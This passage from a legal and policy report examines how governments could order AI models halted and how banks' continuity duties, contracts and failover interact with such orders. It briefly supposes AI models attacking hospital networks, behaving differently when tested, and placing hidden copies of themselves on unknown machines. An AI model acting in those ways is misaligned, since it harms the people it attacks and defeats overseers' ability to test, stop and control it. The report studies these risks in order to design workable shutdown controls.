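Suppose next that the US government orders an American developer to stop serving foreigners, as it did in June 2026, and that our EU bank has relied on the developer's model for two years. The developer must obey its government, but the order has no legal force in the EU, so the bank's duty is unchanged. No higher rule ranks one government's demand above another's. Article 1(3) does not help the bank, because it protects only the security responsibilities of EU member states.

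A supervisor would therefore judge the bank on its preparation. When a bank contracts with a supplier outside the EU for a critical or important function, Article 29 requires it to consider how effectively the supplier's country enforces the law. The bank's recovery plans must also cover political instability in that country.

American export rules can also apply to a product after it leaves the United States. Mayer Brown reported that the letter to Anthropic required a licence for export, re-export and transfers within a foreign country. If our bank had held its own copy of the model, it could have needed US government permission to pass the copy to a sister company in the same city, a requirement that a bank with a New York branch would take seriously.

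The cut-off might not come as an order. Tech Policy Press describes how the US government could threaten the federal contracts of technology companies that serve certain European customers, or use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A private threat would leave the bank with no document to show its supervisor. Even a formal order can be hard to provide, since the US government had not published the June directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared.

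The cause of an outage can remain unclear. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not suspended services to the court, according to Lawfare. A bank in that position would have to explain an outage whose cause its supplier disputed.

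#### The blocking statute

The EU's blocking statute, Council Regulation 2271/96, forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, unless the Commission authorises them to. It also lets them recover damages from whoever caused their loss by applying those laws. The EU adopted the statute in 1996, when the United States was penalising European companies for trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya.

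The statute would not help our bank much. After the 2018 revision, its annex covered American measures against Cuba and Iran but not the export control act that the Commerce Department used in June 2026. The Commission can add a law to the annex, but the 2018 revision took two months from adoption to entry into force, while the June suspension lasted 18 days.

Even a listed law would be hard to block. The statute binds a developer's subsidiary in Dublin but not its parent in California, and the parent can withdraw the model without the subsidiary's help. The Court of Justice has also softened the ban. Telekom Deutschland, a German phone company, ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Iran's Bank Melli after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. The Court ruled in 2021 that if the evidence suggested the company was obeying American law, the company had to prove it had another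 reason for ending the contracts. But the Court also told the German judges to consider whether restoring the contracts would cause the company disproportionate losses. This was a real possibility, because its parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. A developer with most of its business there would have a stronger form of the same argument.

#### Digital sovereignty

The other European response is to depend less on American suppliers. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order, the Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty that includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, according to William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. The proposal deals mainly with what public bodies buy, and would speed up permits for data centres. It is not yet law, and its purchasing rules would not bind private banks.

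American companies control more than 70% of the EU cloud market, and European providers' share has nearly halved since 2017, according to Orrick's *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026). DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) concludes that the EU cannot overcome this reliance in the short to medium term without some continued engagement with American providers. ICLE's *Europe’s Sovereignty Stack* goes further, arguing that Europe cannot realistically insulate the cloud and AI services it most needs from foreign law, ownership and supply chains.

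ICLE is right about the most advanced models, at least for now. Moving our bank to a French-owned data centre would protect its payment ledger from an American order, but not a fraud model that still needs the developer's permission. To protect its fraud checks as well, the bank would have to use a model whose files it holds and whose developer cannot switch it off remotely. European ministers would also find such a model harder to halt, because they could no longer ask one company to withdraw it everywhere. But the machines and their operators would be in Europe, where a minister's order has force.

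### Contracts and force majeure

A supplier that obeys a halt order usually breaks its promise to keep the service running. Force majeure, which excuses a party when an outside event prevents it from performing, will often protect the supplier. English law has no general doctrine of force majeure, so the supplier needs a clause in the contract. The French civil code excuses a party even without such a clause if the event is beyond its control, it could not reasonably have foreseen the event when it signed the contract, and it cannot avoid the effects by appropriate measures.

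Two of those conditions could be hard to meet. Halt orders have been easier to foresee since June 2026, so a supplier that signs a French contract now should expressly name them in it. A customer could also argue that the supplier brought the order on itself by refusing to fix a flaw. A court hearing the damages claim might then have to settle the kind of dispute that David Sacks and Anthropic had in June.

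A force majeure clause often requires the supplier to make reasonable efforts to overcome the problem. The UK Supreme Court limited that duty in 2024, in a dispute over a shipping contract that required payment in dollars. American sanctions on the customer's parent company threatened to delay those payments, so the customer offered euros instead. The court held that the shipowner did not have to accept something the contract did not provide for. By the same reasoning, a cloud company under a halt order would not have to accept our bank's proposal to run the model in a region their contract does not cover.

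Whether an order excuses a supplier also depends on where the contract requires the work to be done. English courts will generally not enforce a promise to do something that is illegal in the country where it must be done, and EU rules let a judge take such illegality into account. An American order may therefore excuse a supplier that agreed to run the model in Virginia. If the contract required the model to run in Ireland, where running it remains lawful, the supplier would have to rely on its force majeure clause.

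Article 28 of the EU act requires that a bank be able to end the contract if circumstances arise that could alter the supplier's performance, and a halt order would probably qualify. Recovering data during a temporary halt is harder, because Article 30 requires the contract to guarantee access to the bank's data only if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes down, or if the contract ends. A bank that wants to retrieve its records from a halted building without first ending the contract needs a separate clause and the minister's permission.

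### Compensation from the state

A firm that loses money through a lawful order may still ask the government for compensation. In June 2026 the Eastern High Court in Copenhagen ordered the Danish state to pay the network operator TDC NET 80 million kroner (about $12 million) of the 195 million it had sought (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). A security agency had ordered the company in 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from part of its fibre network. The court treated this as expropriation under the Danish constitution because TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011, had to replace all of it, and was the only company the order targeted.

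Ćapeta took a less generous view in the Estonian case, which concerned the right to property in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. She regarded Estonia's restrictions as a limit on how Elisa Eesti could use its equipment, not a deprivation of property, so the company would receive compensation only if the burden was disproportionately heavy. According to Covington (2026), one factor against calling the measure a deprivation was that Estonia had let the company keep using Huawei equipment in its 5G network until the end of 2025 and in its older networks until the end of 2029. The national court should also consider whether the company had enough time to adapt and what risks a prudent operator would have anticipated, according to MediaLaws.

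A halt order does not allow years to adapt, which helps an owner claiming expropriation. But the order may last only days, and an owner who gets its chips back undamaged has lost only the use of them. An order to destroy chips or delete a model's files would look much more like expropriation.

Fairness and legal doctrine may also lead to different results. A developer whose own model caused the emergency could have anticipated a halt, but a hospital or bank renting servers in the same building could not. The hospital or bank would have the better moral claim, yet its legal claim could be weaker because the order did not target it, and the Danish court gave weight to targeting.

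In 1942 British forces destroyed an oil company's installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese army. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in 1964 that the Crown owed the company compensation, but Parliament cancelled that right the following year with a retrospective act. UK emergency regulations today may provide for the confiscation or destruction of property "with or without compensation", although human rights law limits how harshly a government can use this power.

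### Asking a court to suspend the order

Judges can suspend an order before they decide whether it is lawful, but firms will seldom get a suspension. In Britain, a court weighs the harm to each side and is very reluctant to stop a public authority from enforcing what appears to be valid law. The EU courts can suspend a Commission measure if the applicant has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage. Financial loss rarely qualifies unless it threatens the firm's survival, because the court can award compensation later.

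The French block on TikTok in New Caledonia shows the difficulty. In May 2024, while the block was in place, a judge of the Conseil d'État refused to suspend it because the applicants had not shown sufficient urgency. The court ruled in their favour in 2025, finding the block unlawful, long after users had regained access.

If the Commission orders a developer to recall a model, a bank that uses the model may not be able to challenge the order in the EU courts. Because the bank is only a customer, it would have to show that the order concerned it directly and individually. A British court requires only a "sufficient interest", which a bank whose payments had stopped would probably have.

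Secret evidence is another likely ground for a challenge. The Court of Justice held in 2013, in an immigration case, that a state may withhold details for security reasons but must tell the person the essence of the grounds. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes how Hungary let judges read classified files while the people affected never learned what the allegations were, and argues that people cannot answer the case against them under this arrangement. If the same principle protects companies, a halt order that gives only "national security" as its reason would be vulnerable.

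A firm should ask the court to suspend only part of the order. A judge who would never allow a dangerous model to restart might well let a bank restart its ledger on other machines in the building, particularly if an engineer could explain how to keep the ledger separate from the model.

### Whether fear and habit delay compliance

Even if all of this is right, halts could still go badly because people may be unsure whether it is safe to obey. Operators train their staff to restore failed systems within minutes, and managers know what an outage costs. When an order arrives, an engineer may wait for a lawyer, who may wait for the board, while the model keeps running. This could happen even when no laws conflict.

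Evidence from other industries supports part of it. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, the neighbouring Claymore platform kept pumping oil into their shared pipeline for about an hour because its manager was reluctant to stop without approval from the company's managers onshore. The oil fed a fire that contributed to the deaths of 167 people. But no public authority had ordered Claymore to stop, and a clear order might have removed the manager's hesitation.

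There is almost no direct evidence of delay in computing cases, and in the best-documented one, Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. The Huawei cases involved long deadlines and lawsuits, but replacing equipment across a national network takes years even for a willing company, so it is hard to tell from them whether fear slowed compliance.

Fear of liability can speed up obedience as well as slow it down, depending on which penalty is worse. Anthropic faced possible criminal prosecution if it kept serving foreigners and owed no continuity duty if it stopped. A British bank under emergency regulations would be in nearly the opposite position, because the penalty for refusal is light, while its regulators can impose unlimited fines for failures of resilience. Hesitation, if it occurs, is most likely at a bank like that, where managers have rehearsed recovery every year but their supervisor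 has never told them how to handle an order to stop.

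## Writing the order so that mandated redundancy does not undo it

A halt order can fail even if every company that receives it obeys at once. Banks have to keep spare capacity and plan for a quick recovery, so they will restart anything the order does not tell them to keep shut down. Whoever drafts the order must decide what to stop, whom to bind, whether to forbid a restart elsewhere, which continuity duties to suspend, and how the order ends.

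### An order that names only the first site

Suppose a bank based in the EU has a British subsidiary, and both release a payment only after an AI model has screened it for fraud. The model runs in a cloud company's region A, and a spare copy is ready in the same company's region B. The bank also has a contract to start another copy at a second cloud company. The bank's recovery time objective for screening is two hours, and the subsidiary's impact tolerance for payments is six hours.

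On a payday Friday, the minister learns that the model is attacking hospital networks and orders the cloud company to shut its data centre in region A. The order does not mention region B, the bank or the second supplier.

The data centre stops at 14:20. By 14:25 the bank's software has moved payment screening to region B, which can screen only 900,000 of the 1.8 million payments that arrive each hour. A queue builds up, so the bank's staff start the model at the second supplier, which can screen another 1.8 million an hour from 16:00. By then about 1.6 million payments are waiting. The two copies together screen 2.7 million an hour and clear the queue by 17:45.

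| Time | Event | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 14:00 | The minister serves the order on the cloud company | Illustrative |
| 14:20 | The data centre in region A stops | Illustrative |
| 14:25 | The model resumes in region B | Illustrative |
| 16:00 | The model starts at the second supplier | Illustrative |
| 16:20 | The bank's two-hour recovery objective runs out | Illustrative; the bank chooses it |
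| 16:20 | The outage passes two hours, one of the thresholds for a major incident | Legal |
| 17:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | Illustrative |
| 17:45 | The queue clears | Illustrative |
| 20:20 | The six-hour impact tolerance would run out | Illustrative; the subsidiary chooses it |
| 21:00 | The initial notification is due, four hours after classification | Legal |
| Saturday 14:25 | The outer limit for that notification passes, 24 hours after the bank noticed the outage | Legal |
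| Monday 21:00 | The intermediate report is due, 72 hours after a notification sent at the deadline | Legal |
| About a month later | The final report is due, one month after the last intermediate report | Legal |

The bank met its recovery objective with 20 minutes to spare, and the disruption lasted less than three and a half hours. The cloud company obeyed the order, the bank followed its continuity plan, and the second supplier honoured its contract. But the dangerous model was off for only five minutes, and it now runs at two sites instead of one.

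#### What officials learn from the incident reports

The bank's incident reports would eventually reveal the restart. Under European Union classification rules, one threshold for a major incident is more than two hours' downtime in a service that supports a critical or important function. The incident generally has to cross a second threshold, such as the number of clients affected, and on a payday it likely would. Partial outages count as downtime, so the slow screening after 14:25 is included.

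*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the reporting deadlines. If a deadline falls on a weekend, some firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks may not do so for the first two reports. The initial notification must state whether the bank activated a continuity plan, and the intermediate report must describe the temporary measures it took to recover.

If the bank reports at its deadline, its supervisor first learns of the recovery at 21:00, more than six and a half hours after the model resumed. The supervisor may not know about the halt order, and the minister may not see the report. If region B had been large enough to take over all the screening, the outage would have lasted five minutes and the bank would probably have had nothing to report. Effective redundancy can therefore keep officials from learning about a restart, so a halt order needs its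 own, faster reporting duty.

### Naming the workload or the site

An order can name a site or a workload, which is a job that computers do, such as running one AI model. A site is easier to describe and check, but an order that names the model applies in region B as well as region A and does not affect the building's other tenants.

The model's name is not enough to identify it. Our bank may have fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on the bank's data, and renamed the result. A digital fingerprint of the files would identify exact copies, but the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single number in them.

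*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024), a 2024 California proposal to regulate developers of the largest AI models, contained a better definition. It covered copies of a model that were unmodified, altered after training, fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing, or combined with other software. An order that used this definition would cover the bank's version whatever the bank called it.

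Officials also have to decide whether the order should name related models. When Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, requests could fall back automatically to the company's Opus-class or Sonnet-class models. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), the research firm Gartner advised companies not to rely on this fallback because of concerns about quality and changed safety behaviour. The danger for a minister is that a fallback model may have the same harmful ability, in which case the order should name it too.

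The best default is for the order to cover the model wherever it runs and list the known sites as places to start. If officials know only that something in a particular building is dangerous, they have to name the building. The order should also forbid the operator and its tenants to move AI workloads out of the building until investigators have identified the dangerous one.

### Choosing whom to bind

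Four kinds of company could stop the model in our example, and each can stop something that the others cannot.

| Addressee | What it can do | What it may be unable to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Withdraw the model everywhere it controls access | Copies that other people hold |
| Cloud company | Stop machines in all its regions without the developer's help | Copies at other cloud companies, or a model it cannot identify among its customers' work |
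| Data centre owner | Cut power to the building | Anything in another building |
| Customer, such as our bank | Turn off its own failover and leave the second supplier's copy off | Other customers' copies |

Working through a cooperative developer is the quickest way to halt a model if the developer controls every copy. The events of June 2026 also show the value of putting the order in writing. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its model. A source at the company told Axios that it was given 90 minutes in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down, without details of the threat. The models were still online when the binding written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

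It is better to address the order to the cloud company first if the developer refuses to comply, is abroad or has lost control of its model. The cloud company can also give customers evidence of why their service stopped. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice from June in which Amazon's cloud business cited the government directive as the reason and told customers that Anthropic's other models still worked. Our bank could show such a notice to its supervisor. A halt order should therefore allow the cloud company to issue one, unless it would warn a suspect.

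Officials tend to forget the customer, although in our example the customer, a bank, did the most to undo the order. Only the bank could have decided not to use its second supplier. Greenberg Traurig warned after the June directive that companies might need their own controls if their software automatically sent requests to a restricted model. A bank should not have to infer such a duty from a letter addressed to someone else. An order addressed to the bank would also strengthen its defence.

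Addressing the order to everyone makes it harder to keep secret and slower to serve. A sensible compromise is to serve it first on the companies that control the running copies and their failover, and to bind anyone else who holds a copy once they receive notice. Except under British emergency regulations, officials would usually have to issue several orders or leave some parties out.

### Forbidding a restart

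An instruction to stop a model does not clearly forbid anyone to start it again somewhere else. The order needs a separate prohibition, which could read:

> You must not start, restore or move the model, or any copy or modified version of it, on any computer. You must not help anyone else to do so. You may move and restart any other service.

The last sentence is meant to protect the bank's customers. Without it, a cautious engineer might also leave the payment ledger off, fearing that any failover would break the order.

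The order should also require the bank and the cloud company to disable automatic failover for the model, and confirm that they have done so, before stopping the running copy. If the cloud company stops the model in region A while failover is still enabled, the spare copy can be running within minutes. If the danger is too urgent to wait for these steps, the order should require the cloud company to stop the copies in both regions at the same moment.

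The order should forbid running stored backups or releasing copies from escrow, but it should also forbid deleting them. Investigators may need the files to find out what went wrong, and deletion would be hard to justify if the order turned out to be a mistake.

The order should approve at least one replacement, such as the bank's older fraud-screening method, for each essential function officials know about. If the order forbids only the named model, the bank may switch to another model with the same fault, but if it forbids every AI model, payments may stop for no good reason.

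If region B is in another country, the minister may have to ask the government there for a matching order.

### Suspending continuity duties expressly

The order should state which continuity duties it suspends, for which functions and for how long. For our bank, these are the duties to restore AI fraud screening within its recovery objective and, in Britain, to keep the payments that depend on it within their impact tolerance.

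Any suspension of resilience law should cover only the delay that obeying the order makes unavoidable. All other duties should stay in force, including the duty to restart payments by another method. A general suspension would excuse a bank that also let its payment ledger fail, and it might remove the incident reports that officials need.

A minister in an EU member state cannot suspend an EU regulation, so the order should instead cite the national security proviso in the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The minister should also ask the bank's supervisor to confirm in writing that it will not treat obeying the order as a breach.

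The order can declare that it suspends continuity duties "for the avoidance of doubt", which leaves open whether the suspension was necessary. Without that phrase, some lawyers would fairly object that a firm receiving a later order with no express suspension could argue that its continuity duty still applies.

If the order imposes secrecy, it should also expressly let the bank tell its supervisor about the order. The bank's initial notification must include the origin of the incident where that information is available, so a bank forbidden to mention the order could not report truthfully.

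### Fixing the duration and the restart test

The June directive had no end date and set no test for lifting it. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to publish the steps that would remove the threat. Mayer Brown suggested the department could publish a control based on technical parameters, so that every developer would know what level of capability worries the government. Either would have helped Anthropic decide what to fix.

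An end date protects the bank and the building's other tenants from an order that officials have forgotten, and it makes the order easier to defend in court. A restart test is meant to keep a dangerous model off until somebody has dealt with the danger. If the order simply lapses at midnight on the seventh day, the bank's software might restart the model a minute later. The order should therefore require firms to remove the model from every automatic restart procedure, so that the model stays off after the order lapses until a person decides to start it.

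Electricity law has an easier version of this problem. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), large customers in a program that pays them to use less power must stay off until the grid emergency ends or they can safely return. Grid operators can measure whether supply again meets demand, but officials have no such measurement for an AI model.

A restart test for a model has to depend on evidence. If the problem is a jailbreak, the order can set a minimum blocking rate. The June directive, for example, could have required the 99% rate that Anthropic's filter later exceeded. If the model acted on its own, a good test result is less reassuring, because the model may behave differently when tested. In that case, the order could require an explanation of the cause, a repair, a check by outside evaluators, and a period of running one isolated copy under supervision.

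The order should also name the official who decides and set a deadline for the decision, perhaps 48 hours after the evidence arrives. Tenants who only shared the building need a quicker test. An engineer's confirmation that their machines hold no copy of the model and have no connection to it should be enough.

### The same Friday with a better order

At 14:00 the minister serves a new order on the cloud company, the developer, the bank and the second supplier. It names the model and every version of it, forbids a restart anywhere, permits the older screening method, suspends the recovery duty for AI screening and expires after seven days. It also requires the firms to report any attempted restart to the minister within an hour. (All these times and capacities are illustrative, apart from the reporting deadlines that follow from EU law.)

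By 14:10 the bank and the cloud company have disabled the model's failover. The cloud company stops the model at 14:20 and leaves the rest of the data centre running. The copy in region B does not start, and the second supplier refuses to start another copy.

The bank brings back its older screening method at 15:00, when 1.2 million payments are waiting. It can screen 2.4 million payments an hour, 600,000 more than arrive, so it clears the queue in two hours. Payments are back to normal at 17:00, before the impact tolerance runs out at 20:20 and 45 minutes earlier than under the first order. The bank restores a form of screening within 40 minutes, against a recovery objective of two hours.

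The outage still lasted more than two hours, so the bank will probably have to report it. If it classifies the incident as major at 17:00, its deadline is again 21:00, but this time it can name the order as the cause.

The better result depends heavily on the older method, which probably misses some frauds that the model would have caught and which the bank may have stopped using. Without it, the bank might have to hold every payment, and by 20:20 it would have 10.8 million payments waiting and exceed its tolerance. The express suspension would then protect the bank from its supervisor, but customers would still be without their wages. Even this order would miss a stolen copy of the model, or one that the model had placed on a machine nobody knew about.

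### Exempting essential services

Ministers will want to spare hospitals, payments and the power supply. How much an exemption costs depends on the scope of the halt.

| Scope | Essential services that stop | Likely exemption | What the exemption leaves available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model halt | Those that depend on the model, such as payments waiting for its fraud check | Named hospitals, banks and utilities keep the model | Running copies of the dangerous model |
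| Hardware halt | Every service that needs AI chips at the named operators, such as software that reads hospital scans | A reserve of chips for essential services | Chips that could run the dangerous model |
| Site halt | Everything in the building, including hospital records and payment ledgers | The essential tenants' ordinary servers stay on | Power, network connections, and storage that could hold a copy of the model |

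A model halt takes down the fewest services, so it needs exemptions least, and exemptions from it are also the most dangerous. Mayer Brown reported that the trusted partners that regained Mythos 5 in June 2026 included organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. If officials had feared what the model might do on its own, that exemption would have left it running where it could cause the most harm. Replacing the halted model, even with a worse one, is usually safer than exempting some users from the halt.

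Exempting even a small percentage of chips from a hardware halt can leave a lot of computing power running. Suppose an operator has 100,000 AI chips and keeps 5% on for hospitals. That leaves 5,000 chips, or 625 servers with eight chips each. If one copy of the dangerous model needs four servers, the exempt machines could run about 156 copies. The hospitals may be using the chips properly, but an intruder or a dishonest operator could use them for something else, and an inspector could not tell the difference by checking the power supply.

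An exemption from a site halt is easier to justify, because without one the halt may cut off a hospital's patient records. Most of those records do not need AI chips, so the operator can leave the hospital's ordinary servers on, switch off every AI chip in the building and cut the network links between the hospital's machines and everyone else's. Ordinary servers can still store a model's files and may be able to run it slowly, but the risk is far smaller than if the whole building stayed on.

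An order should therefore exempt a listed function on listed machines for a limited time, not a whole company. A cloud company that hosts a hospital also hosts thousands of other customers, and a developer with one hospital among its users could otherwise claim that its entire model was essential. The proposed British last-resort clause contains no exemption for essential services, so the minister would have to decide on any exemptions when making the order.

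#### California's duty to weigh the harm

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models promptly, with no exemption for any service. Developers using that capability would have had to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024).

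This approach has the advantage that no capacity stays on automatically. A developer could shut down a model that hospitals used if the danger was great enough, or stop some versions before others. The weakness is that it left the judgement to the developer, which may not know which of its customers are essential and has a commercial reason to find that many are. The bill did require developers to describe in detail, in advance, when they would carry out a full shutdown. A halt order could rely on such a document, but the minister should make the final comparison of harms.

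The bill also limited a developer's "full shutdown" to training and to the models and versions that the developer controlled, so it would not have covered a copy that our bank held at its second supplier. The bill would have separately required companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models. An earlier summary by the California State Assembly had mentioned only training, so the later text was closer to what a halt requires.

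Even that duty applied only when a customer used enough computing to train one of the largest models, which the bill initially defined as those that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. A cluster of the bill's minimum size would need nearly 12 days to reach that total, even at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. A bank that runs a finished model on a few servers uses far less, so its supplier might have had no shutdown duty for that customer. The bill also did not expressly require cluster operators to weigh the harm to critical infrastructure, although shutting down their machines could easily interrupt an essential service.

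SB 1047 gave no official direct power to order a shutdown. The state's attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, which would have been slow in an emergency. The bill is a better model for preparation and definitions than for the order itself.

#### Texas's power to disconnect data centres

Texas has a law for disconnecting data centres, SB 6, although its purpose is to protect the electricity grid. Utilities must have a way to reduce the demand of large customers that connect at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, and any equipment this requires must be in place before the customer connects. Utilities can reduce this demand when a shortage forces controlled power cuts. An energy company executive told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when millions of households lost power during Winter Storm Uri while nearby industrial sites kept running.

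The law exempts only critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities from that requirement. The gas exemption makes sense because cutting power to a gas facility can leave power stations without fuel. Both categories are legally defined before an emergency, so a data centre cannot declare itself essential once one begins. A halt law should also define its exemptions in advance.

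A separate provision shows why the rest of SB 6 would not work as a halt power. It covers sites under the state's connection standards for large customers, normally those above 75 megawatts, that have generators able to meet at least half their demand. In an emergency, the grid operator can have such a site told either to run its generators or to reduce its demand. Both options help the grid equally, but the computers keep running if the site uses its generators.

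Cutting grid power to a data centre would not immediately stop its computers. According to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026), data centres have equipment that disconnects them from the grid within milliseconds of a disturbance and switches them to backup power. An AI model would keep running until the fuel ran out, and deliveries could extend that indefinitely. An order to halt a site therefore has to require the operator to shut down the machines. If officials have to enforce the order by cutting power, they must also disconnect the batteries and generators and stop fuel deliveries.

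In July 2026, the Texas regulators refused a partial exemption for a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm. Its developer, Crusoe, and its planned operator had argued that it should not face the same power cuts as another data centre planned there. Together the two would use about 525 megawatts, roughly twice what the wind farm could generate. The regulators decided that leaving one running would undermine the purpose of cutting the other. Utility Dive reported that the new data centre must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes, if necessary by opening a physical breaker.

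The decision may encourage the redundancy that a halt has to overcome. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, said that this kind of site now essentially needs full backup capacity to run off the grid for a meaningful period. Talley called this an untested assumption, but a company that can lose its grid connection at 30 minutes' notice has good reason to buy generators, and a site with enough of them can keep computing through a disconnection.

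Large shutdowns can endanger essential services. Ricardo de Azevedo, an executive at a company that sells backup power to data centres, told Webb that suddenly losing 2.6 gigawatts of demand in West Texas could take down the grid across the whole region. Ten data centres of 260 megawatts each would draw that much power. A hardware halt that stopped them all in the same second might black out hospitals, even if the order exempted every hospital server. The order should let the grid operator set the sequence and speed of the shutdown, with the most dangerous workload stopped first.

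## Preparing firms and regulators for a halt before it is ordered

The better order in the Friday example worked because the bank still had its older screening method and its engineers could disable failover within ten minutes. A bank that lacks either when the order arrives will not have time to put it in place. Firms and supervisors can do most of the preparation under existing rules. Algorithmic trading rules already require firms to prepare to stop as well as to continue.

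### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Investment firms that trade by algorithm use software to send buy and sell orders to exchanges, often faster than a person could check them. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires these firms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges, which it calls "kill functionality".

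Suppose a firm has 12,000 orders waiting at five exchanges, and 900 of them come from an algorithm that keeps buying the same share. The firm must be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client, so it can cancel the 900 and leave the other 11,100. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset of them, but the firm does not need one button for all its systems.

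Article 14 gives the same firm a continuity duty. The firm must have arrangements for resuming trading promptly "where appropriate", including a move to a backup site if its business warrants one. Those arrangements must also include a policy for using the kill function and a way to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. The firm can meet both duties because one plan, which it tests every year, covers stopping and restarting. Article 15 adds a safeguard that would also suit AI models. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the trading system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

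When a firm cancels its own trading orders, the effect is far narrower than stopping shared computing, because nobody else's systems go down. Each exchange has a complete record of the orders it holds, so the firm can check that none remain, but there is no such record of the copies of an AI model. The firm itself also normally decides whether to cancel. The closest precedent for an official halt is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders after a regulator suspends that member.

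A better model for cloud companies is the rule for firms that let clients trade through their systems. Such a firm must be able to stop any client's orders. If a client passes its access on to its own customers, the firm must be able to tell their orders apart, but it doesn't need to know who those customers are. A cloud company with the same ability could stop one customer's AI model without inspecting everyone else's work.

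### Finding what depends on AI

Our bank already has to map the systems behind its important services. To prepare for a halt, it should also record each AI model's developer, version and hosting company, whether the model needs AI chips, and what dependent software does if the model stops responding.

| Function | Runs on | If an order stops the fraud model | If an order stops all AI chips at the cloud company | Fallback |
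|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment ledger | Ordinary servers | Continues | Continues | None needed |
| Fraud screening | The fraud model | Stops, and payments wait | Stops, and payments wait | Older method on ordinary servers |
| Customer chat | Another developer's model | Continues | Stops | Telephone staff |
| Search for software flaws | A related version of the fraud model | May stop, depending on the order's wording | Stops | Security staff, more slowly |

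The last row is easy to overlook because customers never see that work. The Bank of England warned in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that firms may come to rely on a handful of AI providers for their cyber defences. A halt could then weaken a bank's defences during the attack that prompted the order.

### Choosing a fallback that the order will not stop

Staff cannot read every payment, so a manual fallback needs a simple rule that flags the few worth checking. In an invented example, a bank handles 1.8 million payments an hour at the payday peak. If the rule flags one payment in 1,000, staff have 1,800 to check each hour, which takes 150 analysts at 12 checks an hour each. A bank with 50 analysts can check only 600 an hour, so it must flag no more than one payment in 3,000 and accept more fraud. The board should decide in advance how much extra fraud it will tolerate to get wages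 paid. The bank should also run some real payments through the fallback every month to keep staff in practice and update the rule for new kinds of fraud.

Another AI model is often a poor fallback. It may be a version of the halted model under a different name, or it may depend on the same cloud company. Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that a Microsoft outage in November affected OpenAI as well as police departments, schools and governments. A bank that planned to replace a Microsoft service with an OpenAI model might have lost both. A model from a second American developer could still run under an order against the first developer's model, but not under a US order that covered both companies. Simple software on the bank's own ordinary servers could still run under either order, and during a halt of all AI chips.

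The bank also has to stop its own software from undoing the halt. SC Media's *Cloud resilience model invalidated by systemic threats* (2026) recommends automated failover and describes networks that can reroute traffic between cloud companies within 60 seconds. Automated failover is useful in an ordinary outage, but under a halt order that speed leaves engineers almost no time to intervene. The bank should therefore give its failover software a list of systems it must not start, and check every month that the software does not start them. SC Media also warns that a provider's recovery tools can fail along with its service, so the bank should keep the list and the means to change it outside the cloud company.

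### Deciding when to leave the supplier

A stressed exit plan for a halt must allow for an outage of unknown length. Suppose a bank's fallback lets through an extra £200,000 of fraud a day, and a replacement model costs £3 million and takes ten days to install. If the bank starts replacing the model at once, it loses £2 million to fraud during installation and pays £3 million for the replacement, a total of £5 million. If it waits for the halt to end, its extra fraud losses reach £5 million after 25 days. In a halt as long as the 18-day suspension of June 2026, waiting would be the better choice, at a cost of £3.6 million.

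The bank can't know in advance how long a halt will last, but it can shorten the ten-day installation by testing a replacement and agreeing a contract before any order. If that cut the installation to three days, leaving would be worthwhile after 18 days instead of 25.

### Rehearsing an official halt

Neither EU nor UK rules require a bank to test an ordered halt, though a bank can already choose one as a severe but plausible scenario. It could run the test on a harmless stand-in for the fraud model, so that a mistake would not interrupt real payments. The bank would install the stand-in in both regions and at the second supplier, with the usual failover settings.

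Before the test, the organisers hide an extra copy of the stand-in, renamed and slightly retrained. They email the bank a forged order, and an hour later send a genuine one through the agreed channel. The genuine order forbids any restart and expires after 24 hours. Meanwhile, a test system replays payday traffic. The six-hour limit below is the bank's impact tolerance, and the other limits are examples.

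| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Forged order | Staff reject it after calling the ministry | Anyone stops a system because of it |
| Genuine order | The engineer on duty has verified instructions within 15 minutes | The order waits for a manager who is away |
| Copies | Staff find and stop every copy within an hour, including the hidden one | A copy is still running after an hour |
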